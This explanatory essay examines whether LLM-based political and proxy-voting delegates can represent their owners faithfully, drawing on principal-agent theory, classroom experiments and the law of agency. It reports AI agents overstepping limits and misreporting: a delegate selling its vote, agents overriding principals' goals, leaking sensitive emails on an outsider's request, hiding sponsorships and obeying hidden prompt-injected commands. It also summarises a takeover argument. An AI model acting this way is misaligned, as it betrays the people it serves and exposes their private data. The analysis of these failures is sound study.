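# Can an AI delegate trained on its owner's political views represent that person faithfully?

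## AI political delegates and the principal-agent problem

An AI political delegate is a software agent that runs on a large language model and votes, argues or bargains for its owner, based on that person's political opinions. Interest in such agents comes mostly from citizens, shareholders and members of online organisations lacking the time to read about everything they can vote on.

In November 2024, a California voter's ballot had ten statewide propositions, each with arguments, rebuttals and a fiscal analysis, followed by legislators, judges, school boards and water districts. The official guide was 128 pages long. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who founded the research lab Free Systems, gives these figures in the lab's *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. He says most voters he knows study the top of the ballot, skim a few propositions, and guess or leave blanks by the time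 they reach the judges.

Suppose this voter spends an evening telling an agent what she thinks about taxes, housing and policing, and then lets it decide the rest. American election law does not let software cast a public ballot, so she would have to copy its choices onto the ballot herself. (Shareholders can already appoint someone else to vote for them, which helps explain why so much of the early work on AI delegates concerns company votes.) The agent's choices may be the ones she would have made after reading all 128 pages, but she can't easily check without doing the reading she wanted to avoid.

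### Building a delegate

Builders start by collecting the owner's views. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which thirty undergraduates each built a delegate to vote on shareholder proposals, which investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The students first voted yes or no on ten real proposals in a survey, and Hall's team withheld the answers to test the delegates later. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then interviewed each student.

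Hall had expected students to give quick yes-or-no answers. One student answered about twenty questions, noticed that they kept returning to the topics in her opening statement, and asked for ten that would be hard for her. The next batch included questions on gun control and healthcare. Another told Claude to argue with him. A third answered only five questions but gave a rule, the evidence to consult and the exceptions for each, so that his view on emissions extended to deforestation but not to ESG, the investment label for environmental, social and governance concerns. After ten questions, a fourth asked what Claude had assumed about him, and Claude replied with a principle he had never put into words, that he wanted transparency from companies without new constraints on them. One student skipped the questions and had Claude read the newsletters she follows and draft a "constitution" from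 them. This method is quick, but people also read writers they disagree with, and a reading list gives little indication of which arguments they accept.

In the Stanford class, software gave the model each student's views by saving the student's answers in a preferences file and pasting the file word for word into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every student used the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal numerical weights through further training on the owner's past answers or votes. The owner can open a preferences file, correct a line, and move the file to another company's model. However, the file contains only what somebody wrote down, and everything else comes from the model's general training. Fine-tuning can pick up patterns that the owner never stated, but nobody can identify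 those patterns by reading the weights, and one person's few dozen answers are little data to train on.

To vote, the delegate reads the proposal and its owner's profile, then returns a decision with reasons in a fixed format that the voting software can record. Hall tried this on himself with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5. He deliberately chose an awkward case, a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for reasons Hall recognised as his own. Such reasons help an owner spot a misreading, but they are also generated text, so a persuasive explanation does not prove that the profile produced the vote.

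The wording of a delegate's instructions can also affect its behavior. Hall built a bot to imitate the recommendations of ISS, a firm that advises big investors on how to vote, and found that its agreement with ISS changed noticeably depending on whether the instructions stressed "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability". Two people with the same opinions could therefore get different delegates because they phrased their views differently.

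### How much the owner hands over

The least autonomous delegate only advises. It reads the proposal and recommends how to vote, and the owner casts the vote. Hall used his own delegate this way, and some commercial tools also only advise. The investor-technology company Tumelo sells one called ProxyBeacon to the teams that handle voting at investment firms. Its spokesman told Romanek, in *An AI-Alternative Proxy Advisor*, that those teams keep full control over how they use the reports and can trace any doubtful statement to its source.

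At the next level of autonomy, the delegate votes only on questions that somebody else has set, as the students' delegates did with the ten survey proposals. The owner gives up the final say on each question, but the task is still narrow. Each question has an answer the owner would have given, and an observer can compare it with the delegate's vote.

The comparison gets much harder once a delegate can bargain or choose which questions to take up. In the following week's class, Hall's team put the delegates into a simulated legislature, gave each a hundred tokens, and had them consider the three most divisive proposals from the survey. Delegates could make public statements and pay one another to switch votes. When a delegate accepted a deal, the software enforced the promised vote regardless of what the delegate output later. Students could watch the public record and their own delegate's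 private log, but they could not edit, redirect or veto anything. A list of yes-or-no opinions is poor guidance for bargaining. The delegate also needs a record of how much its owner cares about each issue, what she would trade away, and what she would refuse regardless of the offer.

Hall's larger ambition is at this end of the scale. He described a "digital twin" that shares its owner's values and monitors politics for her in an interview for *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026). Such an agent would first have to decide which council meetings deserve attention.

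The degrees blur in practice. An owner who accepts every recommendation unread has handed over her vote, whatever the software's settings.

### Principals, agents and agency costs

Economists call the Californian voter's difficulty a principal-agent problem. When one person (the principal) lets another (the agent) decide something, the agent may not decide as the principal would wish. Patients run this risk with doctors, shareholders with managers, and voters with legislators. The problem becomes serious only when the agent's aims differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see enough to correct for the difference. For example, a car owner cannot tell whether the brakes need replacing (hidden information) or, afterwards, whether the mechanic replaced them (hidden action). Neither would matter much if the mechanic wanted only what the owner wanted.

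Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard account of what this costs in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Think of a manager who owns the whole of a company. Every dollar he spends on a grander office costs him a dollar. Once he has sold 90% of the shares, the same dollar costs him ten cents and the other shareholders ninety, so he will buy more office than they would like. The shareholders can spend money on watching him, which is monitoring. He can spend money on reassuring them, for example by paying for an independent audit or accepting limits on his powers, which is bonding. Some overspending will survive both, and the harm it does to the shareholders is the residual loss. The agency cost is the sum:

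agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring and bonding take time and money, so eliminating the residual loss, meaning the votes the delegate still gets wrong, is rarely worthwhile. The voter can monitor her delegate by reading its reasons or working through a sample of the propositions herself, but if she checks all ten, she saves no effort. Bonding would fall largely to the provider, the company that trains, hosts or configures the model, which might publish the model's instructions or pay for outside tests.

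Principal-agent theory needs some adjustment to fit software. Human agents want things such as money, leisure or re-election, and contracts work by tying rewards to those wants. An AI delegate has no salary or seat to lose. In the Stanford legislature, the tokens bought nothing outside the game, and Hall concluded that they hardly influenced the delegates. Penalties therefore have to fall on the provider, which does have interests, including other customers and its standing with governments. This means the owner relies on two agents, a program and a company. A delegate's "aims" are shorthand for the direction in which training and instructions push its output, and it can misrepresent its owner without any contrary aim, simply because the profile had too little detail. The classical theory also assumes that principals know what they want and worry about whether the agent will do it, but owners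 of AI delegates often have not made up their minds.

Two more terms come from the study of government. Agency slack is the room an agent has to depart from what the principal wants without anyone stopping it, and shirking is the departure itself. In ordinary English, shirking implies laziness, but in studies of legislatures, a senator who works eighty hours a week is shirking if she votes her own ideology against the wishes of her state. This wider sense is useful for describing software. Every model has defaults, the positions it takes on issues when it has no owner's profile. A delegate that processes every page of the ballot guide and then returns the model's default has shirked, even if its summary is thorough.

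Trying to remove slack in one place can create it in another, as happened with share voting. Fund investors are principals, and investment advisers are their agents. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, begins with a 1988 letter in which the US Department of Labor treated votes on a pension plan's shares as part of the manager's duty to the plan's members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, put the same principle into a 2003 rule, and advisers came to believe they had to vote on everything. SEC letters also indicated that an adviser could avoid its own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes. Advisers responded by buying recommendations from proxy advisory firms, two of which, ISS and Glass Lewis, now control over 90% of the market by Free Systems' count.

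Daly runs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers and was arguing for a change of policy, so his complaint about an "oligopoly" is an advocate's. Still, it is plausible that a remedy for one conflict of interest gave great influence to firms that need not own any shares. Proxywise AI's *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis* argues similarly that concentrating voting power in a few large investors "does not eliminate agency costs; it relocates them". The same point applies to the AI voting software that Proxywise sells.

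### Delegates at work in late 2026

AI has gone furthest in shareholder voting. It appeals to investors with diversified portfolios because they face hundreds of questions a year and, as Levine (2026) points out in *The AI Will Vote the Shares*, almost none of these matter to them economically.

JPMorgan's Proxy IQ is the best-known system. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the bank's asset-management arm would drop the proxy advisers and use this in-house AI platform to analyse more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. Commentators described a larger role for AI. *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) said that the firm would rely solely on an AI-driven voting platform, and Hall wrote of AI voting for $7 trillion of assets.

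The firm's own documents from April describe a more limited use of AI. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026), AI helps to assess filings, gather data and summarise research on those 3,000-odd US meetings, and since 1 April the firm has used no outside adviser's research on US companies except where conflicts of interest or legal rules require it. Under its *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), people still decide the votes. Administrators, stewardship specialists and portfolio managers follow written policies that a committee approves each year, and pass difficult cases upwards. The $7 trillion figure is also too high, because the asset manager oversees about $4.3 trillion, of which some $1.3 trillion is in its equities class, and bonds and cash carry no shareholder votes.

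On this evidence, Proxy IQ is an adviser. It is also not a full political delegate, because it serves the manager's policies rather than any one investor's opinions. Even the firm has no single view to copy, since its portfolio teams may vote differently from one another. In 2025 they split on 2,198 of 100,672 proposals.

Paul Weiss' *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* reports that Wells Fargo, like JPMorgan, uses AI to guide proxy votes. Proxywise ran two pilots in the 2026 season, one with an asset owner and one with a large asset manager, alongside their existing procedures.

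Regulation may soon return proxy votes to individual investors. On 2 December 2026 the SEC said that advisers need not vote every proxy and accepted pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors choose how to vote, according to Almazora's *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (2026). A day later the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said that advisers remain responsible for proxy decisions even when they use proxy advisory firms, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). If pass-through voting spreads, millions of people will receive long ballots and have less time than fund managers to study them, so personal AI delegates are an obvious product to sell them.

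There is less evidence from other settings. Hall reports that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building AI delegates for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members vote on shared funds and rules. For public consultation, Anthropic has used a Claude-based interviewer with more than eighty thousand people, but it gathers opinions for researchers and casts no votes. The most common practice is probably informal use of chatbots. Hall and two colleagues estimate that one in five Americans has asked ChatGPT for political advice.

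### Three views of the delegate

Optimists hold that an AI delegate can be more faithful than a politician because it has no career to protect and can give the hundredth proposition the same attention as the first. Hall hopes that digital twins would stop small, rather extreme groups from capturing school boards and primaries just by showing up. He has a financial stake in the field, as a paid consultant to Meta and the crypto investor a16z crypto, but he also makes many of the arguments for a second view, that a delegate's training and provider pull it away from its owner's views. He argues that replacing human proxy advisers with AI moves some of the ideology into how the prompt is written, and he told Gilson that models' own values sometimes affect their political answers.

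A third view is that copying the owner's opinions, even exactly, is not enough for faithful representation. A representative may owe the owner judgement as well as obedience. Political theory traditionally calls this the trustee role, as opposed to the delegate role.

These views differ first on which preferences a delegate should follow, because what people say in an interview (stated preferences) can differ from what their choices imply (revealed preferences). They also differ on errors, whose direction matters as much as their frequency. Suppose 10,000 owners divide 60 to 40 in favour of a measure and every delegate has a 20% chance of voting the wrong way. The measure still passes, by about 56 to 44, although about 2,000 owners are misrepresented. If the same 20% error rate affects only supporters, the measure fails by about 48 to 52. Errors that lean towards a model's default position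 can therefore change the result.

A separate dispute concerns autonomy. A delegate that votes accurately on a fixed list may behave differently when others argue with it or offer it deals. The optimists' case depends on owners noticing errors and correcting the profile, but an owner too busy to read the ballot may also be too busy to read her delegate's reasons.

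## The case that an AI delegate can be more faithful than a politician

Between 2015 and 2017 the US Congress considered more than 9,000 bills and passed more than 300 laws. César Hidalgo, a physicist then at the MIT Media Lab, cited these figures in a 2018 TED talk to explain why citizens can't vote on everything themselves. He thinks they lack the attention to do so, and that more channels of communication won't help. In *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to questions about the talk, he points out that Madrid lets residents vote online on how to spend tens of millions of euros, but only a few proposals get more than a few dozen votes.

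Hidalgo's alternative was a software agent for each citizen that predicts how she would vote on each bill. She would give it questionnaire answers or her reading habits, choose its prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, and correct its mistakes. She could let it vote automatically or approve each vote herself. The result would be "a senate that has as many senators as we have citizens". Hidalgo wanted the first trials to be unofficial and non-binding, and he admitted that the software of the time wasn't good enough.

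Language models revived the idea. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a proxy that votes when its owner's past behaviour makes her position clear and asks her when it doesn't. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) would let owners decide how much freedom to give their bot. Hall argues in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* that voters can't watch their representatives closely, which frees them to follow their own ideology, make deals with special interests, grandstand or get lazy. He therefore suggests giving everyone a "tireless, automated delegate".

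In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman separates Hall's complaint from Hidalgo's. Some proposals for automating politics target human weaknesses such as fatigue, dishonesty and openness to bribes. Hidalgo instead objects to representation itself. Even a tireless, honest politician would not satisfy him, because she would still be one person acting for many people who disagree with one another.

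Combined, the optimists' argument runs roughly like this:

1. A politician departs from a voter's wishes because she has other voters to serve, a career and income to protect, limited time, and an ideology of her own.
2. An AI delegate has one owner, no career or income, and almost no cost of effort. People can also copy it, test it and replace it.
3. An AI delegate will therefore depart from its owner's wishes less than a politician would.

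### One owner

Suppose a district has three voters and its legislator faces three bills.

| | Tax bill | Housing bill | Policing bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Chloe | no | yes | yes |

If the legislator follows the majority every time, she votes yes on all three. She hasn't shirked, but she has gone against each of her constituents once. If each constituent had their own delegate, that delegate would represent their views in every vote.

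However, if everyone had a delegate, the vote count would settle disagreements that legislators now weigh themselves, and some people would still lose. The same bills would pass except where the present system distorts the count. Schneier and Sanders mention minorities that district boundaries leave persistently unrepresented, and chambers such as the US Senate that do not allot seats by population.

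Company votes have a similar bundling problem. Where large fund managers already offer pass-through voting, investors can only pick from a short menu of ready-made policies, and just 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. An investor who supports climate measures except in the industry she works in has no policy to pick. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor a model trained on her stated preferences. For each proposal the model estimates the probability that she would vote yes, and the fund weights that estimate by her share of its money:

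support = sum over investors of (share of the fund × probability of voting yes)

Suppose three investors hold 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and models estimate their chances of voting yes at 40%, 90% and 80%. Weighted by holdings, support is 0.24 + 0.27 + 0.08, or 59%. If the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, the largest investor counts as a no and support drops to 40%. Fulay and colleagues allow either method. A fund that votes with the majority would therefore vote yes under the first method and no under the second, even if every estimate is accurate.

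The proposal is still untested, and Fulay and colleagues recommend pilots with fund managers. They argue that because most small investors don't vote at all, even a rough delegate could give them more influence than they have now. This is a good response to critics who worry that AI representatives will weaken people's control over decisions.

### No career and no income

An AI delegate doesn't need donors, a second term or a later lobbying job, and it gains nothing from grandstanding. Lechterman grants that automated politicians would be hard to bribe. Fulay and colleagues go further, calling AI representatives "incorruptible".

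That claim is too strong, because there are other ways to influence a vote. When Hall used AI to recommend votes on shareholder proposals, he found that small changes to a proposal's wording could easily flip the recommendation. Whoever drafts the proposal could exploit this without paying anyone. A program can also take a bribe even if it has no use for money. In Hall's classroom legislature, Free Systems reported that one delegate sold its vote for tokens on every proposal.

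A career also restrains politicians. Lechterman notes that representatives have to compete for their constituents' approval, which in principle makes them accountable to every constituent. An AI delegate has no career and doesn't face this pressure, so the optimists need something else to keep it faithful.

The company behind the delegate still has an income to protect. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) discuss this problem in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, although they write mostly about shopping, search and social media. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who moves between two. They argue that today's big platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves, and that agents built by those platforms will probably be the same. An "agent advocate" would instead act only for its user.

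Kapoor and colleagues think an AI company's good intentions are too fragile to rely on. They want advocates to run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, using models whose weights anyone can download, so that a change of corporate strategy can't turn the agent against its user. They also want users to be able to take their data to a competitor. Each agent would carry credentials describing what it can do and linking it to a person or company that others can hold to account, and independent clearinghouses would watch for collusion and fraud when agents deal with each other. Little of this infrastructure exists. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that making sure an agent is loyal to its user is "far from solved", and that a company that starts out building advocates may later change its mind.

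### Almost no cost of effort

A legislator who skims a long bill gains free time, and her constituents will probably never know. Economists call this kind of hidden action moral hazard, and *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes the ordinary human version as cutting corners. An AI delegate has no use for free time, so it lacks this reason to skim.

Reading uses computing power, however, and somebody has to pay for it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) argues that billing for an agent by the amount of computation it uses creates a severe moral hazard of its own. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on providers that can privately swap a high-quality model for a cheaper one. The temptation to save effort thus moves from the representative to the provider, and an owner paying a flat monthly fee would find it hard to tell whether a large model had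 read the whole bill or a small one had read the summary.

Diligence also can't make up for bad information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that relies on a seller's web page, which the buyer never sees and might have rejected. The buyer loses out "without any divergence of interest". A political delegate that studies a campaign's website has the same weakness, and it may well read more of the site than its owner would.

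The owner still has to put in effort. Fulay and colleagues expect that the less time people spend teaching their AI representatives, the less accurately the representatives will capture their views.

### Copying, testing and replacing

A voter can easily test an AI delegate by having it vote on five hundred old bills. She can't ask a candidate to do this before an election, and if she could, the candidate would answer with the election in mind. Such testing is the best substitute optimists have for the career concerns that discipline politicians.

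Schneier and Sanders suggest that an AI proxy guess its owner's answer to a real or invented question and then check with her. The results can be used to set how often the proxy consults her, and they help her judge how far to trust it. Hidalgo would publish the estimated accuracy and bias of every algorithm in his marketplace and let users switch at any time. By contrast, a voter can replace her legislator only every few years, and only if enough other voters agree.

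Testing a delegate requires answers from its owner, so it works better on issues she has already thought about than on the unfamiliar ones she most wanted to hand over. A result also applies only to the version she tested, and the provider may update the model soon afterwards.

Copying one model into ten million delegates has benefits, but the delegates may all share the same blind spots, whereas five hundred legislators have different ones that partly cancel out. Fulay and colleagues compare this risk to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs moved together and worsened a fall in share prices. Hidalgo called human representatives a weak spot because anyone who wants to capture a democracy can start by capturing them. A handful of models voting for everyone would be open to capture in the same way.

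### Reaching the outcome the owner would have reached

So far, a faithful delegate has meant one that votes as its owner would. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose instead judging a delegate by whether the group reaches the result it would have reached if the owner had taken part herself.

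They argue that copying a person's every action is both "too strong" and "too weak" as a test. It is too strong because some of what people do, such as how they phrase a comment, doesn't affect the result. It is too weak because a small mistake in an early round of discussion can grow into a large one by the end.

Suppose a committee of five, including the delegate's owner, decides ten motions by majority. On eight of them, her four colleagues split 4–0 or 3–1, so her vote can't change the result. On the other two, they split 2–2 and she decides. A delegate that votes as she would on only those two motions matches her on 20% of votes, but all ten results are the ones she would have produced. One that gets only those two wrong matches her 80% of the time but reverses both decisions that depended on her.

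Jarrett and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as a gap in how much participants value the result:

gap = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | people, τ], E[Q(ω) | delegates, τ] )

Here τ is the decision procedure, ω is the final outcome, Q gives the value each participant places on that outcome, E is an average over chance, and L measures the difference between the two averages. A gap of zero means perfect representation. The formula takes the worst case, so the result depends on which procedures it covers. If they include one in which the owner decides alone, the delegate with the 20% match rate fails badly.

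This standard is easy to meet in a large electorate, where one vote almost never decides the outcome. A delegate that voted by coin flip would pass as long as everyone else cast their own votes. The standard becomes demanding only when delegates replace many people at once. It also ignores that many voters care about having their own vote recorded correctly even when they lose.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from 1,662 discussions, with 2,290 participants in total, in which groups of three to five people in the UK looked for common ground on political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model acting as mediator drafted a joint statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned two models, one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 30 billion, to write criticisms on a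 participant's behalf. They then tested the models on people and questions that had not appeared in training.

Participants' predicted agreement with the final statement fell significantly when untuned models wrote the criticisms, but little or not at all when fine-tuned models did. In a separate comparison, another AI model judged the new statements against those based on the real criticisms. The small untuned model scored 13% below the best possible result when it replaced one person and 30% below when it replaced the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues suspect that the 13% gap is small because the mediator tends to disregard unusual criticisms. If so, the procedure hid the delegate's mistakes, as in the committee example.

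A person's comments on other questions also helped the models far more than her age, income or party did. In one example, a participant worried that a harsh wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The large fine-tuned model raised the same worry, while the small one just agreed with the draft.

The experiment shows that outcomes can be measured, but it is weaker evidence about whether a delegate could replace a voter. The models already had each person's written opinion on the question and only had to react to a draft. Software, not the participants, estimated how much the participants would have liked the results. The work was first presented in 2023, and far more capable models are now available. Jarrett and colleagues built their representatives to simulate discussions and explicitly did not propose them as substitutes for accountable people.

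### Leanings without a career

A model has no career to protect but can still lean one way politically, just as a senator in her last term still has opinions. Hall told Gilson that in Japan, every model his lab tested advised left-of-centre voters to choose the Communist Party. This is probably because major Japanese news outlets block AI models from their articles, while the party runs a large newspaper with open archives. Removing self-interest would not have prevented this result, since nobody had to bribe or threaten the models to get it.

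The optimists reply that people can find and fix such leanings. Hidalgo proposes auditing the algorithms for bias, then changing their data or training. Hall calls bias a tractable problem and wants many more tests of how models handle political questions. Fulay and colleagues cite research in which models predicted individuals' survey answers with less bias when given detailed personal information. Lavi mostly sets the problem aside, making the proposal conditional on someone solving it.

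This reply has some force. A researcher can ask a model a thousand questions with and without an owner's profile to see which way it leans, and a model, unlike a senator, can be retrained. It is harder to decide what to train it towards, because no default suits everyone. If a company moves a left-leaning model to the centre, the delegates of left-wing owners become less faithful on issues their profiles don't cover. A faithful delegate would have to follow its owner's leanings and ask her when it can't infer them. Schneier and Sanders accept that proxies won't work if they favour the views of the corporation that built them, and for most of today's models that same corporation would do the retraining.

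## The case that training and providers divide the delegate's loyalty

Sceptics think an AI delegate can vote against its owner even without a motive of its own, because the owner is only one of several influences on its votes. Training leaves the model with default positions, which fill the gaps in the owner's profile. The provider adds rules about what the model may do, and may write them with its own business in mind. The delegate also depends on what it can read about a question, and newspapers, parties and website owners decide much of that.

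These influences need different remedies, because an honest company can still train a biased model, and even a balanced model can retrieve a one-sided set of web pages.

### How a default changes a vote

A simple formula shows what a default does:

delegate's position = (1 − w) × owner's view + w × model default + noise

Positions run from 0 (strongly against a measure) to 100 (strongly for it), and the delegate votes yes if its position is above 50. The weight w is the share of the delegate's position that comes from the model instead of the owner. Noise is random variation from one run to the next.

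Suppose the model's default on a rent-control measure is 80 and w is 0.3. Maya likes the measure and Tom mildly dislikes it. Leaving out the noise, their delegates come out as follows:

| | Owner's view | Delegate's position | Error | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 70 | 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 = 73 | 3 | yes (correct) |
| Tom | 40 | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52 | 12 | yes (wrong) |

Both have the same software and the same w, but Tom's error is four times as large. The average error is w × (default − owner's view), so it grows with the owner's distance from the default. Noise mostly cancels over many votes, but the 12-point error is always towards the default.

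A larger error doesn't always mean a wrong vote. An owner at 10 gets a delegate at 31, which is 21 points off but still votes no. With these numbers, the default reverses the votes of owners between about 37 and 50, who oppose the measure weakly. The owner at 10 would be served worse in a negotiation than in a vote, because her delegate might accept a compromise she would refuse.

The formula also implies that a company that tests its delegates only on people like Maya will find small errors. The company may then wrongly conclude that the product works for everyone.

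In practice w varies. It should be low on issues the profile covers and close to 1 on issues it doesn't mention. It may also rise when the instructions ask the model to judge what is best for the owner instead of copying her, or when other agents' arguments sway the delegate.

The default also varies between models and languages. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, favours Western leaders but rates Xi Jinping higher than other models do, especially in simplified Chinese. A bilingual owner might therefore get a somewhat different delegate depending on which language she uses.

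### Does principal-agent theory apply to software?

Some scholars think the theory of agency applies to AI agents, although economists developed it for people with desires, which Tom's delegate lacks. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls the economics and common law of agency "robust analytic frameworks" for many of the problems that AI agents raise. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes a similar case, citing evidence that some agents pursue covert goals.

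An older dispute about AI catastrophe tested how much the theory can tell us. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, and that society could drift towards those goals and away from what people want. For example, a system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the results come back quickly, but it can't learn in the same way whether that vote would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence for themselves, and that humans would eventually lose control.

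The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on agency gives no support for expecting losses on this scale. He distinguished two costs. Agents may earn "agency rents", extra income they can get because their principals and rival agents can't see everything they know and do. Principals may also get less of what they want, which he called agency failure. Hanson expected both costs to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so that better agents leave their principals better off. He noted that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest losses. He also doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing cleverer advisers.

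This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence by itself makes agents disloyal. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because the modest losses depend partly on the models' assumptions. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts enforce contracts, and very few include an agent more capable than the principal. Models that rule out harmful surprises can't show that such surprises are rare. Christiano's forecast also doesn't require unusually large rents, since systems could collect ordinary ones for years and do the damage later.

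Rents are also a poor measure of what can go wrong with a political delegate. Competition can remove them even when monitoring is weak, because a principal with many applicants can offer the lowest pay that anyone will accept. Tom's delegate earns no rent, and Tom still loses his vote. Competition between providers would help him only if customers could see which delegates vote wrongly. Hanson's other category, agency failure, describes Tom's problem better.

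Several of the theory's results still hold when the agent has learned dispositions instead of a wage and a utility function (the economist's description of what someone wants and how much). A consistent lean combined with weak monitoring produces losses, and bad work is harder to catch when outcomes are noisy. It also makes sense to give more freedom to an agent whose leanings are close to one's own, so Maya can safely leave more to her delegate than Tom can to his. One branch of the theory leaves out wages and deals with which actions a principal should allow, and it applies easily to software.

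The results about pay and punishment carry over to AI delegates only where they apply to the provider. Nobody has written down a model's utility function, so people have to test how it responds to a new incentive rather than calculate it. Phelps and Ranson ran an early test in 2023, and a comment under Hanson's essay gives their abstract. In a simple online shopping task, agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principals' objectives. GPT-4 responded less than GPT-3.5 to changes in who knew what and stuck more rigidly to its earlier training, which looks more like a learned disposition than a calculated betrayal.

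### Agents that guess what their owners can afford

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger shopping experiment with recent models. It only compares an agent's inputs with its outputs, without assuming that the agent has intentions or a utility function.

They invented 32 customers, all named Alex, one for each combination of five traits with two possible values: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each Alex wanted a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a PhD programme in computer science. The agent always chose from the same 200 options at the same prices, so a customer's wealth could affect only which ones it recommended.

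Across 325,000 trials on 13 models, eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer customers than to poorer customers who made the same request. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. Most of the difference came from steering richer customers towards more expensive options. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the customer, the average recommended fare was $85 higher for the rich and $51 lower for the poor.

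Some of this may be good service, since rich travellers may want a better seat, and invented customers can't report whether they were happy. Alex's request for the cheapest flight is a clearer test. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended fares averaging $336 to rich customers and $128 to poor ones, while the gap for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was only about $20. The better models mostly followed a clear instruction but guessed at preferences the customer hadn't stated.

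A political delegate could guess in the same way. If it can read its owner's inbox, it might infer from her investment statements that she opposes a wealth tax. The default in the formula would then be the model's guess about people like her. It would serve owners worst when they are unusual for their group, such as rich socialists or conservative union members.

Owners may also find it hard to stop the guessing by withholding information. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked access to financial details, the gap largely disappeared, but when they blocked employment details instead, Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap rose from $284 to $317. Agents that had no profile and could only read emails still worked out who was rich. With the full inbox, their gap on flights averaged a third of what it was with direct access to the profile.

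A fixed price limit worked better than asking for the cheapest option. It nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the branch of agency theory that studies restricting an agent's actions instead of rewarding it. The owner of a political delegate could similarly tell it never to approve a bond above a certain amount, and ordinary software could enforce the rule.

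### One delegate, many parties

No company was paying for recommendations in that experiment, but the provider of a real product may gain from what its agent recommends. It is also legally unclear whom the agent serves.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that American agency law deals with pairs, in which a principal gives instructions and an agent owes her undivided loyalty. Human arrangements often involve firms and sub-agents, but the law still treats each link as a pair. An AI agent has many parties behind it. One company trains the model, another may host it, and a developer adds standing instructions and tools before the user types anything. The user usually can't see or change any of this. Outsiders can also influence the agent, because it processes the text of a web page or email together with its instructions and may obey a command hidden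 in that text.

An agent can be disloyal in this way without being bribed. Cheong and colleagues describe a case, reported by Shapira and colleagues, in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than their owner said the request was urgent. They also cite tests of 23 models by Wu and colleagues, in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The models did this through omission and selective framing, without outright lies.

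Suppose the ballot includes a measure to regulate AI companies. The delegate's provider has a stake in the result and could add a standing instruction to stress the costs of regulation, probably without the owner ever finding out.

An earlier draft of the legal argument, *Agents Aren't Agents*, lists as a misconception the claim that AI agents are more loyal than humans. It accepts that models have no self-interest, but argues that their loyalty is divided from the start because they have no "natural state" apart from the rules that trainers, providers and users impose.

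This argument answers the optimists' claim that a delegate has only one owner, but it is weaker than it seems. Most of a provider's rules don't affect how a delegate represents its owner on an issue such as a water bond. Some division of loyalty is also desirable, because a delegate that obeyed only its owner would help her buy votes if she asked. The main objection is to instructions that serve the provider and are hidden from the owner.

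### A duty of loyalty

Owners currently have little legal protection against such instructions. As *Agents Aren't Agents* points out, courts generally let contracts narrow an agent's duties, and providers can use their terms of service to cap liability or force disputes into arbitration. Lawyers and financial advisers have some duties that no contract can remove, but most fields where AI agents work have no such duties.

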